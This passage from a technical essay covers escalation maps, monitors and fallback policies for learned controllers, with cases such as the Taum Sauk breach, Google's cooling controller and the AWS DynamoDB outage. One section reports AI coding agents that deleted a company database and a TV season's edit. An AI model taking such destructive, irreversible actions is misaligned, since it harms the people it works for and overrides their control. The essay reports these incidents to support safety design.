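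Requiring monitors to agree reduces false alarms but lets more dangers go undetected. *ReAP* (2026) reports how two monitors performed on robots run by two learned controllers, OpenVLA and π₀. A detector looked for failures already visible to the camera, while a predictor estimated whether the robot's next actions would lead to a failure. Each controller made 150 attempts at its tasks.

| Alarm if | OpenVLA: failures caught, of 75 | OpenVLA: false alarms | π₀: failures caught, of 60 | π₀: false alarms |
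|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor reacts | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| The predictor reacts | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| The detector reacts | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Both react | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

For π₀, requiring both monitors to raise an alarm avoids two false alarms but misses 13 more failures, which is a poor trade-off. The choice is harder for OpenVLA, but it isn't necessary if an escalation map assigns level 1 to one alarm and level 2 to two. With OpenVLA, 87 per cent of joint alarms were real, compared with 58 per cent of single ones. Agreement between the monitors is therefore good evidence that a danger exists, but it doesn't measure how severe the danger is.

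Requiring sensors to agree can be disastrous when they guard a hard physical limit. The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri pumped water into a hilltop reservoir, where two sensors near the top of the wall were supposed to stop the pumps if water reached them. FERC, the US energy regulator, found in its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) that after changes to the control program, the pumps would stop only if both sensors were wet. On the morning of 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. The wall failed, the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes, and the water destroyed a house below.

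The agreement rule was only one of several faults. Both sensors sat higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water would already have been flowing over before it reached either one. The ordinary level gauges had come loose and read too low. Still, requiring both sensors to agree seriously reduced protection. If each sensor fails to react one time in 100, independently of the other, a rule that acts on either sensor fails once in 10,000 times, while a rule that requires both fails about once in 50.

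Averages have a different weakness, which is that high scores on other measures can hide a failure on a critical one. If a score gives a critical safety measure a weight of 0.2 and two others 0.4 each, a system with 0 on the critical measure and 1 on the others scores 0.8, which beats a system with 0.7 on all three. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any set of positive weights. Zabolotnii found an example in a software vendor's introductory documentation. The vendor's filter quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6, but an 85 per cent probability that the message is a request for passwords adds only 0.38 to the sum.

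For yes-or-no signals, Zabolotnii proves that a weighted sum makes the same decisions as an "any signal blocks" rule only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. A signal that occurs alone contributes only its own weight, so that weight must reach the threshold. In a test with 63 constructed faults that should have blocked an action, the sum let 56 through at the published weights. With weights and a threshold chosen in hindsight, it matched the "any signal blocks" rule but had no advantage over it. Neither rule helps with a danger that no monitor measures. When another company's AI model wrote new cases, both rules let through 35 of 79 faults.

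Adding up weak signs can still be useful, because several small anomalies can then raise the severity level together. *A Non-Intrusive Traffic Analysis Framework for Authorization Risk Detection and Coordinated Response* (2026), on web security, computes a weighted sum but also sets a minimum score for each high-risk condition. The final risk is the higher of the sum and any minimum that applies, so good readings cannot cancel a very bad one.

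### ARC-2's objection to voting

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose a scheme for supervising robots after certification. They consider three measurements: how far the robot's behaviour has moved from its certified state, how fast the deviation is growing, and whether several subsystems are deviating together. They argue against escalating whenever two of the three cross their thresholds, because the size and growth of a deviation indicate severity, whereas a link between subsystems indicates the kind of fault. Linked deviations suggest a problem with the whole model, but the problem may be mild.

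An invented example with a single catastrophic reading shows whether the objection matters. One robot suddenly can't recognise people, and another has a slightly worn wheel that affects both its steering and its battery use.

| | Threshold | Blind robot, first check | Blind robot, second check | Worn wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the deviation | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Growth since the last check | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 |
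| Subsystems deviating | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Votes | | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The objection is correct. If the rule requires all three votes, it never reacts to the blind robot. If it requires two, it reacts at the first check but relaxes at the second because the deviation has stopped growing, even though the robot still can't see anyone. The two-vote rule also keeps the worn wheel on alert. Changing the size threshold would not help, since even an enormous deviation counts as only one vote.

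Eide and Holt replace the vote with four separate triggers. A collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the permitted area starts a safe transition at once. An extreme value on any single dimension immediately narrows what the robot may do, which covers the case of the blind robot. Deviations that are large, growing and linked confirm a "behavioural spiral" and start withdrawing permission in stages. A weighted score across all dimensions leads only to minor responses, such as more frequent monitoring.

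Where nobody has data to calibrate that score, however, Eide and Holt allow a provisional two-of-three vote, with the link between subsystems reduced to yes or no. They argue that this keeps severity and structure apart, but the link is still one of the three votes, and the table above would be the same. The vote is tolerable only because the other triggers have already dealt with extreme readings. They also quarantine a single very bad capability score until a second observation or a check of its origin confirms it. Presumably this delays only the robot's lasting downgrade and not the immediate restriction, since otherwise the response to a catastrophic reading would be delayed too. They give no thresholds and have not tested the scheme on real or simulated data.

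The objection doesn't apply to several sensors that measure the same quantity. Process plants often install three and act when two agree. If the sensors measure pressure, for example, the vote establishes whether it is really 12 bar, and the pressure determines the severity.

### Grading by duration

Dai and colleagues base severity mainly on how long trouble lasts. Their rule has three steps:

| Condition | Response |
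|---|---|
| A reading breaches a hard threshold | The software narrows the set of actions open to the controller |
| The breach persists | A conservative policy takes over |
| The high-risk state is sustained | A person must authorise actions before the system commits to them |

The first response is mild, so a false alarm that ends within minutes never replaces the controller. This suits monitors with many false alarms, like the tank's prediction monitor, but is less suitable for physical limits. Suppose that at a depth of 9.6 m the first response only stops the controller from pumping faster, and that a breach counts as persistent after three one-minute readings. The overflow valve then receives its order two minutes late, and in the worst case the water reaches 10.1 m and floods the pump house. Like the persistence rules for alarms, this rule needs an exception for readings that leave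 no time to wait.

Dai and colleagues shift the steps when they apply the rule to supply chains. The first breach immediately restores a simple ordering policy that tops up stock to a fixed level, and a persistent breach already requires human authorisation. This makes sense because the simple policy costs little and decisions take hours to weeks, which leaves time to ask someone. But an operator therefore can't copy the rule without deciding how costly each fallback is. The paper is conceptual and leaves the operator to set the numbers behind "persistent" and "sustained".

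### Grading by what is left: the grid's energy emergencies

North American grid operators have for years used a three-level scale of energy emergency alerts (EEAs), which appears in NERC's emergency operations standard, EOP-011-4. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-07* describes the standard as mandatory and enforceable. The alert level depends on the resources a region still has.

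| Level | Situation in the region |
|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All available generation is in use, and there is concern about keeping the required reserves |
| EEA 2 | The region can't meet its expected energy needs and has started emergency measures, but it still has its minimum reserves |
| EEA 3 | The region can't keep its minimum reserves, and power cuts to ordinary customers are imminent or under way |

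The same failure can therefore lead to different levels, even when its size and duration are the same. Losing a large power station on a mild spring night may cause no alert, while losing it during a winter storm may lead directly to EEA 3. The standard explicitly allows this jump, since levels need not follow in order.

Whether reserves are a "concern" is a matter of judgement, so two people could assign different levels to the same situation. To avoid this, the standard lets only the reliability coordinator declare an alert. That works for shortages that develop over hours, but it would not have worked in the 22 seconds after the transformer trip in Spain.

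A severity level can also determine when an operator may use temporary powers. According to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), an emergency order on 24 January 2026 allowed the Texas grid operator to call on backup generators at data centres and other large customers, but only as a last resort just before or during an EEA 3. This authority expired on 27 January.

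### Climbing when a response fails

Some recent robot designs use a ladder, in which the next step depends on whether the last one worked. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no safe action available tries four steps in order until one succeeds: it brakes to a stop, backs up to its last good position, searches more widely for a new plan, and asks a person to drive it. Read literally, this means the robot would never get past the first step, because braking is supposed to be always available. "Success" presumably means that the robot has a safe way to continue its task. The paper usefully treats the frequency of each step as a result to report alongside the number of collisions, since a robot that stops constantly is safe but can't do its job.

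*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), the proposal that ARC-2 extends, requires the robot to take the same steps after any exception, whatever its severity. The robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. Severity depends on the harm. A procedural deviation is logged, a minor injury or near miss automatically suspends the robot's permission, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. This keeps the robot's immediate behaviour simple, since it doesn't have to judge an injury before putting down a tray, but a scale of harm can only be applied after the event.

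The software that tunes Meta's data classifier has similar escalation levels and keeps track of earlier faults. It moves from normal operation to a cautious mode when improvements slow down, and pauses when quality is in doubt. It can move back by itself when results recover. But if a systemic fault repeats, it enters a state called Diagnosing, which Meta says it can't leave on its own. Tuning then stops and a person takes over. If an escalation map didn't track repeated faults, a system could fail briefly every hour, recover each time, and be treated as having only a series of minor breaches.

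Meta's tuning software can stop without harm because the last approved rules continue to classify data. A pump or a traffic signal has to keep working, so its version of Diagnosing should lock the controller into the fallback policy until a person releases it.

### A map for the tank

The tank needs protection from flooding, from a faulty model and from running dry. This map has one monitor for each danger and assigns the highest severity level that any of them reaches. The depths follow from the valve's trip point of 9.6 m, and the other figures are illustrative.

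| Monitor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured depth | 9.0 m | 9.3 m | 9.6 m |
| Rise beyond the prediction, every 5 minutes | 3.09 cm | 3.09 cm at three checks in a row | 4 cm |
| Forecast time until the highest taps run dry | 6 hours | 2 hours | None |

The levels have these consequences:

| Level | Control of the water | Decision-maker | Also notified | Review within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
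| 1 | The learned controller, restricted to depths between 6 and 9 m | Duty engineer | Nobody | 24 hours |
| 2 | A fixed rule that starts the pumps at 6 m and stops them at 8 m | Duty engineer | Control room | 4 hours |
| 3 | The valve shuts the inlet, and the town uses the stored water | Operations manager | Control room and town officials | 1 hour |

At the false-alarm rates calculated earlier, the prediction monitor would needlessly trigger the fixed rule about 13 times a year and close the inlet about three times a year.

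### Two breaches at once

If the depth is 9.3 m and the water has risen 3.2 cm more than predicted, the monitors indicate levels 2 and 1, respectively. The overall severity is level 2. The levels aren't added to make level 3, which is right because the valve still has time to act if the water reaches 9.6 m.

A different pair of readings shows a mistake in the map. On a hot afternoon, the tank is down to 3 m and the highest taps will run dry in 90 minutes, which is level 2. A faulty reading then suggests that the water has unexpectedly risen 4.2 cm, which is level 3, so the valve shuts the inlet even though the tank is nearly empty. The water would have needed at least 140 minutes to reach the upper limit. The map gives every reading a level and never gives a worse reading a lower level, but it still brings on the shortage because closing the inlet, which prevents overfilling, also stops the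 tank from refilling.

The remedy is to count a rise of 4 cm as level 3 only when the tank is deeper than 8 m, and otherwise as level 2. The fixed rule then starts the pumps, because the depth is below 6 m. The map keeps its properties, since a deeper tank can raise the severity level but never lower it.

### A reading that hovers

During steady rain, the depth may stay around 9.3 m but vary by a centimetre, which could make the severity level switch back and forth. Hysteresis prevents this, for example by ending level 2 only when the depth falls below 9.1 m. The map then needs the previous level as an extra input.

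Hovering around the threshold also defeats the rule requiring three breaches in a row, as it did the overload counter on the simulated power grid. Requiring three breaches in the last five checks would catch more of these cases but cause some more false alarms. The same problem can occur when a system returns to its normal mode. In *JW-ASTClaw* (2026), a solar telescope's control software switches to a simpler mode after three failed connections in a row to its remote language model, but returns after a single success. If each connection attempt had a 50% chance of success, the telescope would leave its full mode after 14 attempts on average and return after two more.

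A rule like Meta's is a sensible addition for the tank. If the map assigns level 2 for the third time in a day, the fixed rule stays in control until the duty engineer releases it.

### A slow drift

In the earlier example, the newly paved field upstream makes the water rise 0.6 cm more than predicted on average. No single reading stands out, but the number of readings that exceed the prediction by more than 3.09 cm increases from 105 to about 670 a year, and the number that exceed it by more than 4 cm increases from 3 to about 35. The map would treat each of these readings as a separate minor or serious event.

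Eide and Holt argue that a gradual change in the surroundings needs a different response from a fault in the system. Engineers approved the robot, or here the controller, for conditions that no longer exist, so they should approve it again for the new ones, even though it hasn't deteriorated. The tank example supports this argument, because the paved field may also have made the valve's trip point wrong. If the water in the tank can now rise by 0.06 m a minute in a storm instead of 0.05, the trip point has to fall from 9.6 to 9.54 m, and no severity level in the map would make that correction.

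But a new approval can take weeks, and ARC-2 doesn't restrict the system in the meantime. The tank's operator could lower the trip point straight away and hold the controller at level 1 until the work is finished. A CUSUM breach on the prediction errors could start this process.

### A lost sensor

Suppose the depth sensor stops reporting after a reading of 8.4 m. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which covers data centre control, recommends choosing a substitute based on the kind of measurement. Software can replace a slowly changing quantity with a forecast and a wider margin of error. For a safety-critical quantity, it should assume a cautious bound. If no safe substitute exists, it should stop optimising.

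Depth is safety-critical, so the software assumes the fastest possible rise. It goes to level 1 as soon as the signal disappears and then estimates the depth as 8.4 m plus 0.05 m for every minute without a signal. After 18 minutes this estimate reaches 9.3 m, the threshold for level 2. But the fixed rule at level 2 starts and stops the pumps using only the depth signal, which is missing. The map should therefore go directly from level 1 to level 3 and shut the inlet, which is safe for several hours because the tank was nearly full. An engineer who reaches the tank within the 18 minutes can measure the depth by hand, enter it, and restart the count from that depth.

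## What makes a fallback policy safe

The tank's fixed pumping rule is simple and engineers have checked it, but it is useless once the depth sensor fails.

A fallback policy is a control rule that specifies an action for every situation in which it may take over and keeps the service running until someone decides what to do next. Operators can respond to a breach in four other ways, which engineers sometimes also call fallbacks.

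| Response | At the tank | Safe when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy | A fixed rule starts the pumps at 6 m and stops them at 8 m | It meets the four conditions below | It relies on the part that failed |
| Shutdown | The pumps stop | The system is harmless at rest and people can wait | People need the service, or other equipment has to take over the load |
| Holding the last output | The pumps keep running as before | Conditions change slowly | The last output was the mistake |
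| Narrowing the allowed actions | The learned controller stays in charge, but only between 6 and 9 m | The controller is sound and merely close to a limit | The controller is faulty, or the rescue requires a forbidden action |
| Manual operation | An engineer switches the pumps | Decisions are few and slow | The system changes faster than a person can follow |

### Stopping, holding, narrowing and manual control

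Stopping a plant is different from stopping the program that controls it. If the tank's learned controller crashes while the pumps are on, they may simply keep running, so the tank holds the last output whether or not anyone chose this. The time for which holding is safe is the distance to the edge of the recoverable region divided by the fastest possible change. From a depth of 8.4 m this is

(9.7 − 8.4) ÷ 0.05 = 26 minutes

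because the valve can prevent a flood from any depth up to 9.7 m. From 9.6 m it is only two minutes. Holding is therefore useful for bridging a short gap, such as a lost connection, but it does nothing about a controller that has just ordered too much pumping.

Narrowing what the learned controller may do keeps its advantages and removes its most extreme actions. In data-centre cooling, this seems to work better than relying on training alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that learned to imitate existing control, with software correcting its actions. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than controllers that learned only from penalties. But a narrow range can also slow recovery. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a hotel's cooling that may move a valve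 by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. A closed valve therefore takes 50 minutes to open fully, even if the room is already too hot.

Manual operation has limited capacity. The hotel's controller computes valve positions for 104 units every five minutes, so an engineer who took over would face 1,248 decisions an hour. In practice, the engineer would set the valves to reasonable positions and leave them there, which amounts to holding an output.

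### Four conditions

A fallback policy is safe to switch to if it meets four conditions:

1. It can recover from every state in which a monitor may trigger it.
2. It does not depend on anything that may have failed.
3. It has enough capacity for the load at the moment of takeover, including any work that has piled up.
4. People or software exercise it regularly.

Nobody can meet the second condition completely, because the tank's fixed rule and its learned controller have to use the same pumps. Engineers can at least list the shared parts and prepare another response in case each one fails. If the depth sensor fails, that response is to shut the inlet.

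The fourth condition matters because a fallback that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the tank's valve seizes about once in ten years. If engineers test it once a year, a seized valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the tank has no working valve about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4 per cent. The share of time without a working valve is roughly λτ/2, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. If nobody tests the valve for ten years, the chance that it has seized by then is 63 per cent.

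### Google's cooling controller

Google has run a learned controller with a fallback on real infrastructure since at least 2018. In 2016, its data centres began using a program that recommended cooling settings, but operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict the energy use and temperature each possible action would produce. It discarded actions with uncertain predictions and chose the one that used the least energy within the safety limits. Software at the data centre checked that choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

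If the AI program violated a safety limit, the system automatically switched from AI control to a "neutral state". Operators could also end AI control at any time, which returned cooling to the rules that had previously run it. In both cases the software made the transfer gradually to avoid a sudden change in the equipment.

The old rules do well on the second and third conditions. They ran on site, so losing the cloud connection would not have disabled them, and they had already cooled the same buildings. Google also confined the learned controller to a narrower operating range than it could have used. This gave up some savings but presumably kept the plant close to conditions the old rules could handle. Efficiency still improved by about 12 per cent at launch and about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state or report how often the system switched to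 it, so their post is better evidence of a sensible design than of how well the fallback worked.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because a program that predicts and then optimises may be something else. The label makes little difference to the choice of fallback, since the predictions came from neural networks either way.

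### Two buildings that changed controllers every day

DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane later tested a similar controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent compared with Trane's rule-based controller.

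Control returned to Trane's rules if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action. Either company could also switch the learned controller off by hand. The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's measurements, and some of these conflicted, so in some five-minute steps no action was permitted. This can happen to any controller restricted by many separate rules, which is a good reason to have a complete fallback policy as well as limits.

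To compare the two controllers fairly, the researchers alternated between them daily for three months at each site, so the fallback took over about 45 times per site and ran for a full day each time. Few standby systems run this often. However, the handovers were planned and the tests avoided the year's most extreme weather, so they are weaker evidence of how the fallback would perform after a fault in a heatwave.

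The chillers, the large machines that cool the water, make the first condition harder to meet than it looks. To limit wear, each chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours. If the learned controller turns one off and the building warms up 30 minutes later, the monitor triggers and the rules take over, but they may have to wait another 90 minutes before restarting the chiller. Luo and colleagues used a separate set of written rules to decide how many chillers ran. They let the learned controller choose only settings with short-lived effects, so it could not leave the plant one chiller short at a handover.

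Their results also showed that a fallback can violate the very limit that triggers it. Some limits were so tight that Trane's rules violated them too, and at a similar rate. The hotel controller may have the same problem. Its software demotes it automatically when its measured violation rate reaches 60 per cent. In a simulation of one unit, the hotel's ordinary control was outside the comfort limits 57.4 per cent of the time. If the two figures measure the same thing, a much stricter threshold would replace the learned controller with a worse one.

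### What operators have deployed since

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 in a Chinese data centre serving a large video website. The controller used 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy per unit of server load, and the air in front of the servers never exceeded the limit of 25 °C. The operator first let it control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. While the other units stayed on conventional control, they could compensate for some of the learned controller's mistakes. Giving it all 11 units produced the largest savings but removed that protection.

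The software also averaged each command with the previous four. This prevents sudden jumps, but after an abrupt change in the servers' load, the controller's new settings take 20 minutes to come into full effect.

Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning has helped reduce energy and water use in the company's data centres. Phaidra, a start-up that sells AI control for cooling, announced in March 2026 that it was controlling liquid cooling on production Nvidia systems (*News & announcements*). The hotel controller has been in shadow mode since September 2026.

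Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that data centres increasingly use AI to optimise cooling, but warns that one site's savings may be a poor guide to another's. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage. Both can be true if most of the AI in use recommends settings or makes predictions. All of these sources describe savings in more detail than failures, so there is little public evidence of how well the fallbacks work when they are needed.

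### An empty record at Amazon

Detailed accounts of failing fallbacks are available only for conventional automation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company's own account, explains how a fault in its Northern Virginia cloud region disrupted services for more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. The programs involved followed written rules, and none was a learned controller.

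DynamoDB is a database service on which many of Amazon's other services depend. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon changes these records constantly as it adds or repairs machines, and two programs do the work. The Planner decides which machines should be listed and writes a plan. The Enactor applies the plan to the directory. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres, so that losing one group doesn't stop the updates. Just before midnight, two of the copies interfered with each other:

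1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to every name. It then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
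5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which by then was the plan in force. The record for DynamoDB's main name was suddenly empty.
6. With the active plan missing, no Enactor could apply a later one, so the automation could not repair the record.

In the Simplex architecture, software checks each action immediately before carrying it out. Here, the Enactor checked only once before a long series of actions. If it had repeated the check as part of each change to the directory, it would have rejected the old plan. All three copies of the Enactor had this flaw, and running more than one made the fault possible, because the fault required a race between copies.

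The system also lacked a simple fallback for an empty record. A rule that kept the last working addresses would probably have been adequate for some hours, because the machines behind them had not failed and a slightly outdated list is much better than none.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | The record becomes empty, and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the DNS record as the cause |
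| 01:15 | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services and repair tools needed for the recovery |
| 02:25 | Engineers have restored all DNS information |
| 05:28 | Amazon's physical servers can accept new virtual servers again |
| 09:36 | Engineers disable the load balancers' automatic failover |
| 13:50 | New virtual servers start normally |
| 14:20 | The disruption ends |

People needed 2 hours and 37 minutes to restore a record that the automation had emptied instantly. The disruption continued for almost twelve more hours, mostly because of events during the recovery.

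### Fallbacks that needed the failed service

Several other services had fallbacks. AWS reports that customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could use those copies, although the data was slightly out of date. These copies met the second condition.

The data-warehouse service Redshift, which automatically replaces any machine whose credentials expire, did worse. During the disruption, credentials expired but new machines could not start, so the replacement process got stuck and left some data warehouses unavailable. Amazon finished restoring them at 04:05 on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB's record was restored. Replacement is a reasonable remedy for one faulty machine, but it depends on the rest of the cloud working.

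Amazon's customer support site moved to another region as planned. It was also built to bypass a program that looks up account details if that program failed to respond. Instead, the program returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. The site's designers had not prepared for invalid responses, a common gap in fallbacks because missing responses are much easier to detect.

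### A recovery without a procedure

A management program tracks the physical machines that host the virtual servers Amazon rents out. It renews a lease with each machine every few minutes, and a machine without a lease can't host new virtual servers. The renewals depend on the DynamoDB database, so while it was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers that were already running were unaffected, so holding the last state was safe for them all night.

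When DynamoDB returned at 02:25, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts expired before the program could finish them, and it put them back in the queue. Waiting would not have helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the program handles 100 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 500. With 5,000 in the queue, it completes the first 500 and then makes no more progress, because it spends all its time on requests that have already expired and must go to the back of the queue.

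AWS says it had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Engineers cautiously tried several remedies. At 04:14 they limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the management program, which emptied its queues. By 05:28 every machine had a lease. The recovery took three hours, longer than the original fault.

The renewal process worked every few minutes in normal operation, but always from a state in which almost every machine had a lease. Regular use therefore hadn't tested whether it could recover when starting with no leases, which was when people needed it most. Amazon is now building tests of this recovery. An operator of learned controllers could likewise test its fallback from the worst states in which the fallback may have to take over, as well as from ordinary ones.

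### A failover that removed healthy machines

The next problem began with a fallback meant to remove faulty machines. A load balancer distributes requests among many machines. Amazon's software regularly checks each machine's health and removes it from the directory if the check fails. If too much of one zone (a separate group of data centres) seems unhealthy, the software directs traffic away from the whole zone.

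After 05:28, new virtual servers started faster than Amazon could update its network to reach them. The health-checking software used some of these servers before their connections worked, so checks failed even though the machines under test were healthy. The next check often succeeded, so machines kept leaving and re-entering service. This switching overloaded the health-checking software and delayed its checks, which triggered the failover of entire zones. Applications lost healthy machines, and some no longer had enough for their traffic.

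AWS reports that monitoring detected the problem at 06:52. Engineers disabled the automatic failover at 09:36, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the errors. For the 2 hours and 44 minutes in between, the failover software relied on a misleading monitor even though the engineers had a working one.

Amazon's remedy is a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Amazon has not published the limit, but an invented example shows how one works. A load balancer has 12 machines, four in each of three zones. Each machine can handle 10 requests a second, and the load balancer receives 70 a second. The health checks fail in two zones.

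| | Without a limit: 4 machines remain | At most 4 removed: 8 remain |
|---|---|---|
| The checks are wrong and all the machines work | 57% of requests succeed | 100% succeed |
| The checks are right and two zones are down | 57% succeed | 50% succeed |

The limit prevents a serious failure if the checks are wrong. If they are right, it leaves four dead machines in service, but this lowers the share of traffic served by only 7 percentage points because the healthy machines could not have handled all the traffic anyway. The checks are likely to be wrong when they report so many machines dead at once. If each machine fails independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least half of the 12 are down together is about one in a billion, so a shared cause or a broken health check is a far better explanation.

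The limit also has to suit the speed at which people respond. A limit of one zone per hour would have let the load balancer drop the second zone long before Amazon's engineers intervened. The limit also applies to each load balancer separately, so thousands of them could still remove a great deal of capacity together.

### AI agents and deletions that nobody can undo

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, often with access to live systems. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds and then generated an apology. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server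 and erased months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

Neither case involved pumps or power lines, but both show that a single action can take a system from a normal state to one from which no fallback policy can recover it. Nine seconds is less time than an engineer needs to read a notification, and even an instant handover to a simpler program would not have restored the data. Software therefore has to check such actions before the agent carries them out, or make them reversible.

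The easiest way to make a deletion reversible is to delay it. The agent's command hides the database at once, but the storage system erases it only after, say, seven days. During that week, the fallback is to restore the hidden copy. The agent's password must not also let it shorten the delay or delete the backups, since the fallback would then depend on the agent that failed. Amazon's clean-up program, which involved no AI, also erased data without a delay. If it had waited an hour before erasing old plans, DynamoDB's record would have pointed to somewhat outdated addresses for a while, and an Enactor could probably have replaced them with the next plan.

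### When many controllers fall back at once

A fallback that is safe for one controller may be dangerous when a thousand use it at the same time. Suppose a city has 1,000 buildings with learned heating controllers, and each falls back to an ordinary thermostat 13 times a year for four hours. If the breaches are independent, about six buildings are in fallback at any moment (1,000 × 13 × 4 ÷ 8,760), which a grid operator would hardly notice.

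But breaches often have a common cause, such as a faulty software update or the loss of a cloud service that all the controllers use. Suppose each building draws 40 kilowatts on average, but 100 kilowatts for the first half hour after its thermostat takes over on a cold evening, to bring every room up to 21 °C. If all 1,000 buildings switch at once, their demand jumps from 40 to 100 megawatts. If the local grid can supply only 60, it fails, and all the buildings lose their heating because of a fault that would otherwise have left some rooms chilly at worst, even though each thermostat worked exactly as tested. The disconnections in Spain followed the same pattern.

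Fallbacks can also cause harm in combination. During Amazon's disruption, failed health checks caused software to shut down machines belonging to Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand. This is usually harmless because new machines soon replace the old ones, but new machines could not start properly that morning. Removing machines was safe only if replacements could start, so testing either fallback alone would not have revealed the problem. Engineers slowed background jobs so that the remaining machines could serve customers who were waiting for a response.

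Operators can reduce the danger by spreading the takeovers over time. In the heating example, a building that is still waiting holds its last output and continues to draw 40 kilowatts. If the starting times are spread evenly over 90 minutes, at most a third of the buildings are warming up at once, and demand peaks at

40 + 333 × 0.06 ≈ 60 megawatts

which the grid can just supply. Each building can draw its own delay at random, so the method needs no central computer that might itself be part of the failure. A random draw is never perfectly even, however, and the operator should allow somewhat more than 90 minutes.

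A fallback can be delayed only if holding is safe for that long. Holding is safe for an hour and a half in a cool room, but the tank's valve has to act as soon as the water reaches 9.6 m. For fallbacks that protect a hard limit, engineers have to build the surrounding system to withstand all of them at once. If fifty tanks shut their inlets during the same storm, for instance, the drains need to have room for the diverted water before the storm begins. Driverless taxis are in between. A car that stops and waits for remote help is safe on its own, but a hundred of them can block the streets and leave the few people who could help with a long queue.

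## Who is notified and what is recorded

People can use the time a fallback policy gives them only if they know it has taken over. When the tank's valve shuts the inlet, the operations manager has to decide what happens next, households may need to save water, and a regulator may want an explanation, so each needs a different message.

| | Alert | Public notice | Official report |
|---|---|---|---|
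| Recipient | The person who must act | The people affected | A regulator or other authority |
| Content | The reading and its threshold, what the fallback is doing, the decision required and its deadline | What will change, when, and what to do about it | What happened, how many people it affected, known causes and planned repairs |
| Channel | A call or page that the recipient must acknowledge | Text message, local radio, a sign at the door | The authority's own form |
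| Deadline | Seconds or minutes | Before people feel the effect, if possible | Hours or days, usually set by law |

Operators often combine these messages, for example by sending one email to a long list. The manager then has to search for the urgent request among paragraphs written for the regulator, and the households receive a depth in metres that they cannot interpret.

The messages also need different triggers. On the figures used earlier, false alarms would close the tank's inlet about three times a year, and the manager has to know at once each time. But the tank is nearly full when the inlet closes, so the town still has water for hours. Residents should get a text only if the closure is likely to last long enough to affect the supply, or they will learn to ignore the texts.

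### When nobody answers

Software can confirm that it sent an alert but not that anyone read it, so the recipient has to acknowledge it. Suppose the tank's software calls the operations manager, then a deputy, then the control room's supervisor, waiting five minutes for an answer after each call. If each person has an 80 per cent chance of answering within that time, independently of the others, nobody answers in 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of cases. In those cases, the calls use up 15 of the 60 minutes allowed for the review.

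Calls that all use the same telephone network can fail together. If that network is down 2 per cent of the time, the chance that nobody answers rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.008 = 2.8 per cent. Adding a fourth person lowers it only to 2.2 per cent. Also sending every call over a second, independent network with the same failure rate lowers it to 0.8 per cent, so the operator should add the second network before a fourth person. Telephone lines for outsiders, such as the Waymo hotline that went unanswered, also need re-routing.

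Acknowledging an alarm should stop the calls but not the review timer, because people may acknowledge an alarm without acting on it, as the operators in Stauffer's sample did.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

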